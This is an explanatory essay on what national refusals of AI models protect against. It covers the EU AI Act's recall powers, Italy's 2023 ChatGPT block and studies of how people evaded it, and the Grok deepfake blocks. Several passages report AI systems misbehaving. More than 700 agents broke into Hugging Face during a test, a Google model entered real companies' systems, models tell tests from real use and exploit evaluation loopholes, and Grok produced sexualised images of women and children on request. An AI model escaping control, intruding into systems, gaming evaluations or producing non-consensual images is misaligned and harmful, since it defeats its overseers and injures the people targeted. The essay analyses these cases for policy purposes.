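# Local and cross-border AI harms: what a national refusal of a model protects

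## National refusals of AI models and the two kinds of harm

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, which a developer has tuned on large amounts of data. The best-known models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, come from a handful of companies, most of them American, and people use them all over the world. A government that distrusts one of these models can refuse it by stopping the developer from offering it in the country, barring people from using it there, or ordering its withdrawal. Other governments may accept the same model. If a country refuses a model and its neighbours accept it, what does the refusal protect its residents from?

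Whether a national refusal of an AI model protects people in that country depends on how the harm reaches them. Some harms happen only because somebody inside the country used the model, as when a patient follows its bad advice. Others can come from someone using a model in another country, and a refusal at home does not prevent those. The usual headings of AI policy (privacy, cybercrime, weapons) do not separate the two groups, so each harm has to be examined individually. The type of refusal also matters, because governments have more than one way of keeping a model out and each leaves different gaps.

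### How a model reaches a country

Most people use AI models through a website or phone app, which sends their questions to a model running on the developer's servers, often in another country. Businesses tend to use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model still runs on the developer's machines or a cloud company's. Firms also use the API to build the model into their own products, such as a bank's help desk or a programming tool, and the people using those products may not know which model they are using.

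The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the model's numerical parameters so that anyone can copy and run it. The model can then run on a computer inside the country with no connection to the developer, and nobody can recall the copies.

A regulator who wants to keep a model out of a country will usually start with a market order to the company that supplies it. The company must then close its website, app and API to customers in the country, and products that depend on the API lose the model too. The order depends on the company's compliance, so it works best against a firm with revenue or staff in that market. A regulator can also use a market order to require a developer to stop distributing open weights there, but the order doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

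A network block needs no cooperation from the developer. The government orders domestic internet companies to stop carrying traffic to the model's addresses, which cuts off the website and usually the app and the API. But users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through another country. They can also still reach the model through products whose servers are abroad, because those servers' requests to the model don't pass through the blocked networks. If the model has open weights, the government can block one download page, but the same files may still be available on another.

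The third kind of refusal comes from the host state, the state whose law governs the developer and where the model is trained or run. Its government can use export controls to forbid the developer to supply foreigners. Such an order cuts off the website, the API and the products built on it for everyone it covers, even in countries whose own governments never refused the model. It can also keep weights from becoming public if it is issued before they are published. The United States issued an order on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The New Indian Express, in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, reported that the EU needed months to get Anthropic's Mythos model for testing after US export control orders. An EU official, speaking anonymously, admitted that this could happen again.

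### The European Union's power to order a model off the market

The EU's AI Act, agreed in 2024, contains the most developed market order now in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that these powers cover any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm from a model, whether through cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, a loss of control, or an incident with chemical, biological,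 radiological or nuclear material.

The power to refuse a model sits in Article 93. Under the official text, which the Commission publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request three sorts of measure from a provider:

- steps to comply with the provider's basic duties under the Act;
- measures to reduce a risk, where an evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union;
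- restriction of the model's availability on the market, or its withdrawal or recall.

The last of these is the refusal. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall is meant to apply to what customers already have. The article lets the Commission "request" each measure, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter with the model still on sale.

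The scope of the refusal depends on what "making available on the market" means. The Act's definition, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, covers any commercial supply of a model for use or distribution on the EU market, whether paid or free. This includes a free app, but not a model that a developer in another country runs on its own servers and supplies to nobody in Europe.

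Before using Article 93, the Commission can take milder steps. It can demand documents and information under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91* and, if the replies fall short, test the model itself under Article 92. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives the detailed rules for such tests, in force since 10 August 2026, including how a provider must grant access and how the Commission picks independent experts. However, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected, and a regulator might clear a model that it would have refused on better evidence.

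So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dated the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which looks too late, since Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The exercise was less about safety than that number suggests. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked those companies, which had not published proper summaries of their training data, about transparency and copyright. A separate set of requests dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release.

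The safety questions followed a run of accidents in 2026, when several developers lost track of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) described the best-known case, in which more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models worked together during a test to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered a question about OpenAI's agents with an open threat: "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) thought it was new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents. He added that the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

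After the threat, the Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that officials had learned of some cases from the press. ECO reported that she also said the Commission always starts by requesting information and that investigations remain possible. By her account, no formal investigation had begun, although in October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as "investigating" the two companies.

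None of this amounts to an order. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarised an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to move from requests to evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission had therefore probably not removed a model by then. Mätzler's analysis, published on 2 December, was also about the requests. Article 93 therefore appeared to be unused four months after it became enforceable.

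The restraint is partly practical and partly political. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the AI Office's staff of around 125 too small. The official who spoke to The New Indian Express conceded that the EU may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms, given how much Europe depends on American technology.

Regnier has nonetheless told Europeans that they "can feel safe at home". Critics point out that the agents escaped during tests, which EU rules may not cover. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts are unsure how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. Google had by then also disclosed that one of its models had entered the systems of three real companies during a test. Benifei and three other members of the Parliament argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development.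 Regnier disagrees, saying the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards against any provider that suffers a loss of control affecting the EU's internal market.

Even if Regnier is right about the law, taking a model off the European market would not have stopped those agents, because they were running in a developer's test, which did not require any European customers. The risk-reducing measures in the middle of Article 93's list might have helped, because they involve changes to how a developer works, including in its own laboratories. A company meets these demands for safer conduct largely because it wants to keep selling in Europe. Withdrawing the model from sale is a separate measure that protects against other harms.

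### A test for sorting harms

Whether a harm is local or cross-border depends on where the model runs, where the person or agent directing it is, and where the injury falls. Together, these locations show whether refusing the model at home would prevent the injury to a resident. It would if the harm is local, meaning that it arises only when somebody uses the model inside the country. A harm is cross-border if everything leading up to the injury can happen abroad.

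| Harm | Where the model runs | Who directs it | Where the injury falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot gives wrong advice | Provider's servers, at home or abroad | A patient at home | On the patient | Local |
| A chat log leaks | Provider's servers, at home or abroad | A resident who typed in private details | On that resident | Local |
| A sexual deepfake | Anywhere | Anyone who has a photograph of the victim | On the victim | Local if the maker is at home, cross-border if not |
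| A cyberattack | Abroad | An attacker abroad | On a hospital or firm at home | Cross-border |
| An engineered pandemic | Abroad | A group with a laboratory abroad | On everyone the infection reaches | Cross-border |
| A loss of control | Developer's servers abroad | The agent itself, outside its instructions | On any system it can reach online | Cross-border |

Whether a harm is local depends mostly on whether the events leading to it require someone in the country, and less on where the model runs. The medical chatbot may run in a data centre on another continent, but the harm is still local because there is no bad advice to follow unless a patient in the country asks a question.

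The leaked chat log is a local harm for the same reason. A refusal prevents new conversations but does not remove those already stored on the provider's servers, so a government that acts a year after launch leaves a year of logs exposed.

How much a national refusal protects people from deepfakes depends on where the maker is. The EU now has a refusal aimed at this harm, separate from Article 93. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned placing on its market, or using within its borders, AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep such "nudification" apps from spreading. If those companies cooperate, a schoolboy in Lyon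 will find it harder to make an image of a classmate. But someone in a country without such a ban can still make the same image and post it where her friends will see it, leaving only the image to act against.

Each label in the last column applies only to the path in that row, and the same kind of harm can also occur by another path. Privacy is the clearest example. A clinic abroad that once treated a resident of the refusing state may paste her records into a model that is legal there. A developer may train a model in its own country on web pages about people who live in another. Both are privacy harms that can occur without anyone in the refusing state using the model.

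Cyberattacks can be local as well as cross-border. A dismissed employee may use a chatbot at home to break into the network of his old firm, three streets away. If his government has refused the model, he loses easy access to it, but he may still reach it through a VPN or use a different model. An organised group can also move to a country that permits the model and work from there. A refusal may therefore prevent only part of a local harm. How much of the harm remains has to be calculated, and the calculation matters most for an engineered pandemic.

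Official lists of AI risks group them differently. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Malicious use includes both fake intimate images and biological weapons, though a national refusal offers some protection against the first and very little against the second. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control. A minister could learn a good deal from such a list about how dangerous each risk is, but not which risks a national refusal would affect.

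The 2026 edition of that survey also has a narrower scope. It focuses on risks from the most capable models and omits privacy, bias and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Many of the omitted harms are local. The survey still covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues describe firmer grounds for worry about these than a year earlier. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, and evidence grew that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. The survey makes no policy recommendations.

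Economists would call a cross-border harm an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A country that admits a model gets the benefits of using it, while some of the risk falls on residents of countries that refused it. Governments also have a weak incentive to refuse. A country that refuses a model loses all the benefits of using it, but if its refusal lowers the risk of a pandemic or a runaway agent, its neighbours are safer too without giving anything up, so each government would do better if others refused first.

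Virkkunen seems to see the problem similarly. She has warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. Uuk, citing a Financial Times report, wrote that the Commission is pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. A useful agreement would need to include the United States, where most leading developers are based and President Trump firmly opposes regulating them. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw an opening in November 2026, after Mr Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress, but she expected talks to take time.

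## Privacy and consumer harms: Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

A national refusal should work best against privacy and consumer harms, because most of them are local. In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, kept ChatGPT out of the country for four weeks. Economists later used this episode to study how people respond when their government blocks a model.

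### The order and its grounds

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, the Garante's president used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's board ratified the order on 8 April.

The breach prompted the order, but the Garante had broader objections. In the press release reproduced by VareseNews (2023), it complained that OpenAI did not tell people what it did with their data and, above all, had no legal basis for collecting it. The fuller wording in La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia* (2023) shows that the Garante meant the mass collection of personal data to train the model. The Garante's later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), also lists two other grounds for the order: ChatGPT produced inaccurate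 information about people, and it had no filter to keep children out.

The Garante addressed its order to OpenAI, making it a market order rather than a network block. The company had 20 days to explain how it would comply. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI itself cut off users in Italy and offered to cooperate.

### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI's managers met the Garante's board by video on 5 April, and the company then asked the Garante in writing to end the block. The Garante replied with nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would suspend the block once OpenAI had met the seven due by 30 April.

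| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it uses personal data in training | 30 April | Anyone whose data it collected, including non-users |
| Offer a tool for objecting to the use of data it obtained from third parties | 30 April | Anyone whose data it collected, including non-users |
| Offer a tool for correcting false output about a person or, if that is technically impossible, erasing the person's data | 30 April | Anyone whose data it collected, including non-users |
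| Show users the privacy notice before they register or return | 30 April | Users |
| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Users |
| Offer a tool for objecting to training on one's own chats | 30 April | Users |
| Ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Minors |
| Submit a plan for verifying age | 31 May, with a start by 30 September | Minors |
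| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May | Everyone in Italy |

On 28 April, ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023) reported that the service was back. *At the speed of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes a page OpenAI added to explain to users and non-users what personal data it trains on. OpenAI also created a form that let all European users keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The Garante welcomed these changes but still wanted proper age verification and the information campaign. The new age gate relied on the age users entered, so a twelve-year-old could get past it by lying.

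### What the block protected

While it lasted, the block protected people in Italy by preventing new use. Residents who complied sent OpenAI no new chats, opened no accounts and gave it no card numbers, so a second breach in April, had there been one, could not have exposed any of these. Children who could not get around the block could not use ChatGPT at all, so it protected them more than the age gate that replaced it.

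However, the block did not affect the data OpenAI already had, including conversations and payment details from before the order. OpenAI had also trained its models on text from the internet, and the Garante wanted Italians to know that this text had probably included personal data about them, even if they had never used ChatGPT. Blocking the service in Italy did not change those models, so somebody in Madrid could still ask ChatGPT about a dentist in Milan and get a false answer. The block did least to protect residents from the collection of training data, which the Garante had objected to most strongly.

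Italy's conditions for ChatGPT's return protected people whom the block could not, because they changed OpenAI's conduct. Three of the conditions gave rights to people who had never used the service, and OpenAI accepted them because it wanted to reopen in Italy. These rights were limited, since a person had to discover the problem and then object or ask for a correction. But OpenAI offered its opt-out form across Europe, so users in France benefited from Italy's refusal without losing access to ChatGPT. The milder measures in Article 93 of the AI Act can likewise protect people whom withdrawing a model would not.

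### The annulled fine and the DeepSeek order

The Garante continued its investigation after the service returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It accused the company of not reporting the breach, training models without first identifying a legal basis, giving people too little information, lacking age checks and not running the campaign the Garante had demanded in 2023.

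In a judgment of 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company with a base in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that base is. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante had sent Ireland the files on violations it considered ongoing and kept the files on those it considered complete. The judge held that it should have handed over the entire case because it had not yet reached a final decision.

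The ruling leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law in training its models, because the judge did not examine the company's other nine objections. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the ruling as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The judgment also cites an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets any national authority take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people. An authority in Italy's position could therefore still order an emergency block, even if it has to leave the final penalty to Ireland.

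The Garante had difficulty getting DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to accept that European law applied to it at all. The Garante asked for information on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to the GDPR. It also said it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called this reply wholly insufficient.

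On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The reasons given in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) included a privacy policy only in English, the storage of users' data in China, and the lack of a representative in the EU. The Garante called the restriction "definitive", although its investigation was still open.

On the day of its order against DeepSeek, the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy, but the website still worked and anyone who had already registered could log in. The Garante could threaten fines and criminal penalties, but it had much less bargaining power than in 2023, when OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back, because DeepSeek denied having entered the Italian market.

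### Measuring evasion in Italy

How much a block protects people depends on how many of them stay off the service. Evasion, the share of the refused activity that continues anyway, is hard to measure because someone using a VPN appears to be in another country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, studied it indirectly through programmers' work on GitHub, a website where people store and share code.

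Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy over the same days after the block, so that anything affecting all three countries equally cancels out. Their main measure was whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download.

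On the first two working days after the block, the chance that an Italian user published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half its usual level of 2.4%. Over the next three working days, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that the block had cut output by about 50% until people found ways around it.

This conclusion rests on narrow evidence. Releases are rare, and the fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or another organisation on their profile. Broader measures, such as the number of changes users made to code, showed no significant effect.

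*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which replaces the first paper, covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and adds Spain to the comparison. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four working days before the block with the four after it, and separated users by experience, measured by account age. They found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reports of bugs or other tasks to resolve), though this last result was only weakly significant.

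One possible explanation is that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not spot, so they did better without it. Kreitmeir and Raschky also say that it may simply have distracted them. Either way, the 50% figure is a poor guide to how much the block harmed Italian programmers. The better estimate is that it did them little or no harm over those four days. Neither paper shows what a longer block would have done.

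The evidence on evasion is the same in both papers. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data on other EU countries to build a "synthetic" Italy, an estimate of what would have happened without the block. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points higher than this estimate, on an index that tracks relative interest in a topic, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor, free software that hides a user's location by passing the connection through a chain of other computers, also changed. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%, while use of ordinary entry points barely changed.

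These figures show that some Italians looked for a way around the block and that some probably found one, but not how many. A person who searches for a VPN may never install it, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on actual VPN use. They note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work computers. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that was built with OpenAI's technology but not affected by the block. A quick return to normal work could therefore reflect evasion, a switch to another tool, or a block that had made little difference.

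### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examines a much longer restriction. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in countries including China, Russia and Iran, and early users needed an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country to open an account. If the restriction had kept people out, scientists in those countries should have used ChatGPT less than scientists elsewhere.

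Bao and colleagues looked for traces of ChatGPT in the abstracts of preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", which made the polished abstracts easier to detect. The researchers then ran the program on preprints in biology, medicine, computing and related fields.

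By August 2023, it flagged about 22% of abstracts from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. China's first major legal chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of that month. Bao and colleagues found no sign that the restrictions had reduced use. They point to a market that emerged after ChatGPT's launch, where people in restricted countries could buy accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediary servers.

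Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more because they have to publish in English, and without the restriction their use might have been higher still. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found higher use where OpenAI offered no access. This partly accounts for the language difference. But Chinese papers made up more than 80% of those from restricted countries, so the comparison is largely between China and its neighbours, which differ in more than access to ChatGPT.

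Up to 5 February 2023, ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, so the program was unlikely to be detecting text from a rival. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between restricted and other countries in that period, but hardly anyone seems to have been using ChatGPT for abstracts yet. In the biomedical papers, the baseline rate of flagged abstracts was 2.6%, barely above the 2.0% to 2.4% that the program wrongly flagged in papers from before ChatGPT. With so little use to detect, the comparison could easily have missed a large effect.

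Bao and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They inferred use from wording, looked only at abstracts, and could not rule out the use of other models in the later months. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting around restrictions, and have more reason to try. The study is good evidence that a motivated, skilled group can keep using a refused model on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary consumers, or about how many Italians kept using ChatGPT during the four-week block.

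### Whom evasion endangers

For many privacy harms, a government can tolerate a lot of evasion. If a fifth of a country's users get around a block, and all users face a similar risk of having their chats leaked, the block still prevents about four-fifths of the harm. A programmer in Turin who uses a VPN to reach ChatGPT exposes his own conversations but does not endanger a neighbour who stays off it. If he is an adult who understands the risk, he has also chosen it. The exception is a user who puts somebody else at risk, for instance by pasting in a colleague's medical details or making a fake image of a classmate.

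The same rate of evasion has different consequences when the user intends to hurt other people. If one person in a million wants a model's help with a weapon, it doesn't help his victims that four-fifths of the country has obeyed the block, and he has a stronger reason than most to evade it. A block may still deter someone who is impulsive or has few technical skills, but a determined attacker can buy a VPN as easily as a student can. To estimate what a refusal prevents in such a case, we would need to know how much of the danger comes from people who evade it, and we can't get that from a count of VPN searches or polished abstracts.

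## Sexual deepfakes: the blocks of Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia in 2026

A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-generated image or video that falsely shows a real person naked or in a sexual pose. The harm is only partly local, since the maker may live in another country. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia tried to stop such images by blocking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The images and the two blocks

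xAI also owns the social network X, where Grok has its own account. Users could ask that account to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of people began asking it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. The requests multiplied on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

Malaysia's communications regulator first sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding effective technical safeguards and moderation, according to TechNode Global (2026). In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report offensive images, according to Michigan Public (2026). That would have been little help to a victim, since other people could see an image before anyone reported it.

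On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers. TechSpot (2026) found that this only stopped free users from making requests in public replies to Grok. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing a picture in the X app, and the separate Grok app had not changed.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights (The Jakarta Post, *Govt temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images*, 2026). Her ministry also summoned X's officials. Malaysia restricted access a day later and said it would keep the restriction until effective safeguards were in place. Both governments left X open.

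X announced wider limits on 14 January and met Malaysian officials a week later. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X confirmed that the required measures were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction on Grok* (2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, based on a written commitment from X. In The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026), a ministry official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process". The blocks lasted twelve days in Malaysia and about three weeks in Indonesia.

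### How many images Grok made

The most cautious estimate comes from a New York Times article, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok's account posted on X. The account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million images, were probably sexualised images of women.

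The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period as sexualised, then applied that share, 65%, to a total of 4.6 million. The estimates differ at least partly because the CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sample size explains little of the difference, since 20,000 images are enough to estimate such a share to within a percentage point.

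The CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. This figure is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

Neither total is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some women may have asked for pictures of themselves. But both estimates leave out images made privately in Grok's own app. Both totals are worldwide, so they don't show how many of the people pictured lived in Indonesia or Malaysia.

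### Three victims in Jakarta

Ayu, Dewi and Sari are three hypothetical women in Jakarta. In the first days after Indonesia's block, somebody wants to make a sexual image of each of them.

Ayu's neighbour has a photograph of her and wants to use Grok to undress her in it. The block protects Ayu if it keeps him off Grok. He might get around it with a VPN, as some Italians probably did with ChatGPT, but that would take some effort.

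A stranger in Toronto notices Dewi's photograph. He can use Grok to make a sexual deepfake from it, because the Indonesian order doesn't apply in Canada. Grok posts the image on X, which is still open in Indonesia, so Dewi's colleagues can see it. If Indonesia had blocked X as well, fewer people around her would have seen the image, but it would still exist and someone could send it to them another way.

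Sari's classmate, who also lives in Jakarta, uploads her picture to a face-swapping app unrelated to Grok. The harm is local because everything leading up to it happens in Indonesia. Blocking Grok does not protect her from it, though the government could in principle prevent it by refusing the app.

Only Ayu gains from the block, and she may lose that protection if her neighbour finds the app that Sari's classmate used.

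### When the neighbour switches tools

Substitution is the share of the stopped activity that moves to another model and does the same harm. It differs from evasion, where people go on using the refused model. Suppose people in Indonesia would have made 100 sexual images with Grok during the block. If they still make 20 of them through VPNs, the block stops 80. If they then make 40 of those 80 with another model, substitution is 50% and the block prevents 40 images. As this invented example shows, a block that most people obey can still prevent less than half of the harm.

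Ayu's neighbour would have plenty of alternatives to Grok. Euronews (2026) describes a market of phone apps, specialised websites and automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram, often advertised as art or entertainment. For *Dangerous by Design*, the Tech Transparency Project, an American research group, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for terms such as "nudify" and "face swap", downloaded the top ten results for each, and tried them on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. It found that 18 of 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of 49 from Google's could undress the women or show them scantily clad.

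The apps the researchers identified had 483 million downloads. Many users presumably wanted an ordinary photo editor or face swap, so the figure shows how available the apps are but is a poor measure of abuse. One developer was based in Jakarta. Its app had earlier put a woman's face on a topless body, but by the second test it would only put her in a bikini.

Open-weight image models are even harder to remove, because a block does not affect copies people have already downloaded. No company can check what people ask their own copies to produce, and users may be able to strip out the developer's safeguards.

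Even so, many of Grok's users probably did not switch to other tools. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told the Times that earlier nudification tools had never had Grok's ease of use, distribution or place inside a large platform. The number of images Grok posted rose about fourteenfold in nine days, which suggests that many users were joining in a craze. Someone who typed a request under a stranger's photograph for a laugh might not bother to look for a separate app. If he did, he would also have to post the result himself, which Grok's account had done for him. A man who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend is much more likely to make the effort, though.

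Nobody seems to have measured how many Grok users in the two countries moved to other tools, so the blocks may have prevented many images by casual users but done little to stop more determined abusers.

### The EU's ban on nudification systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the EU's AI Act, has banned a class of AI systems since 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent.

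A provider may not put a system on the European market in either of two cases:

- The provider intends the system to make such material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people report.

An app marketed as a way to undress women in images fails the first test. The second test applies to general image tools such as Grok, which can stay on sale if their safeguards are good enough. Those safeguards might include filters on requests and images, or training the model to refuse. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the Irish law firm William Fry, suggests that a provider would struggle to satisfy the second test with terms of use alone.

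The ban on using these systems is narrower. It applies to someone who sets out to make the prohibited material, but William Fry points out that the AI Act exempts people using AI for purely personal purposes. If Ayu and her neighbour lived in Lyon, his legal risk would come mostly from French criminal law rather than the AI Act.

The ban would also have missed much of what appeared on X in January. It excludes images in which a person's intimate parts stay covered, such as a picture of an adult woman in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating she finds it. The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million images are therefore a poor guide to how many the European rule would have prevented.

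Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. Many of the firms are also based outside the EU. The Tech Transparency Project traced apps to developers in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Pakistan and Armenia, and a European authority may find it hard to collect even a small fine from them.

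Apple and Google are much easier to find. On the ban's first day, the Commission sent them and Meta questions under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Brussels Times reported that the Commission asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women, and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. There was some reason to include Meta, since Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted at least 11,336 advertisements for nudifier sites on its platforms since February 2026, of which Meta eventually removed about 86%.

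A ban on all such tools does more than a block on one model to stop people from switching to another, because the other tools are illegal too. Under a similar law in Indonesia, neither Ayu's neighbour nor Sari's classmate could lawfully get a replacement for Grok from an app store. The stores would also have to look for these apps, so the government would not have to identify every one before its citizens did. Dewi would gain little, because the man in Toronto could still use any tool that Canada allowed.

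Distributors do not always check carefully, though. The Commission had already asked Apple and Google about nudification apps in October 2025, according to The Standard's *EU grills Apple, Snapchat, YouTube over risks to children*. The following January, the Tech Transparency Project found more than 100 of them in the two companies' app stores. Each company removed more than two dozen, but the researchers later found more. Nudification tools on websites and Telegram don't need an app store. Under the regulation, what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, for example as open source.

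### Whether the blocks changed Grok

A defender of the blocks could reply that their main effect was to put pressure on X, which changed its product. If the blocks caused changes that applied worldwide, they helped Dewi too, because Grok would have been more likely to refuse when the man in Toronto asked it to undress her.

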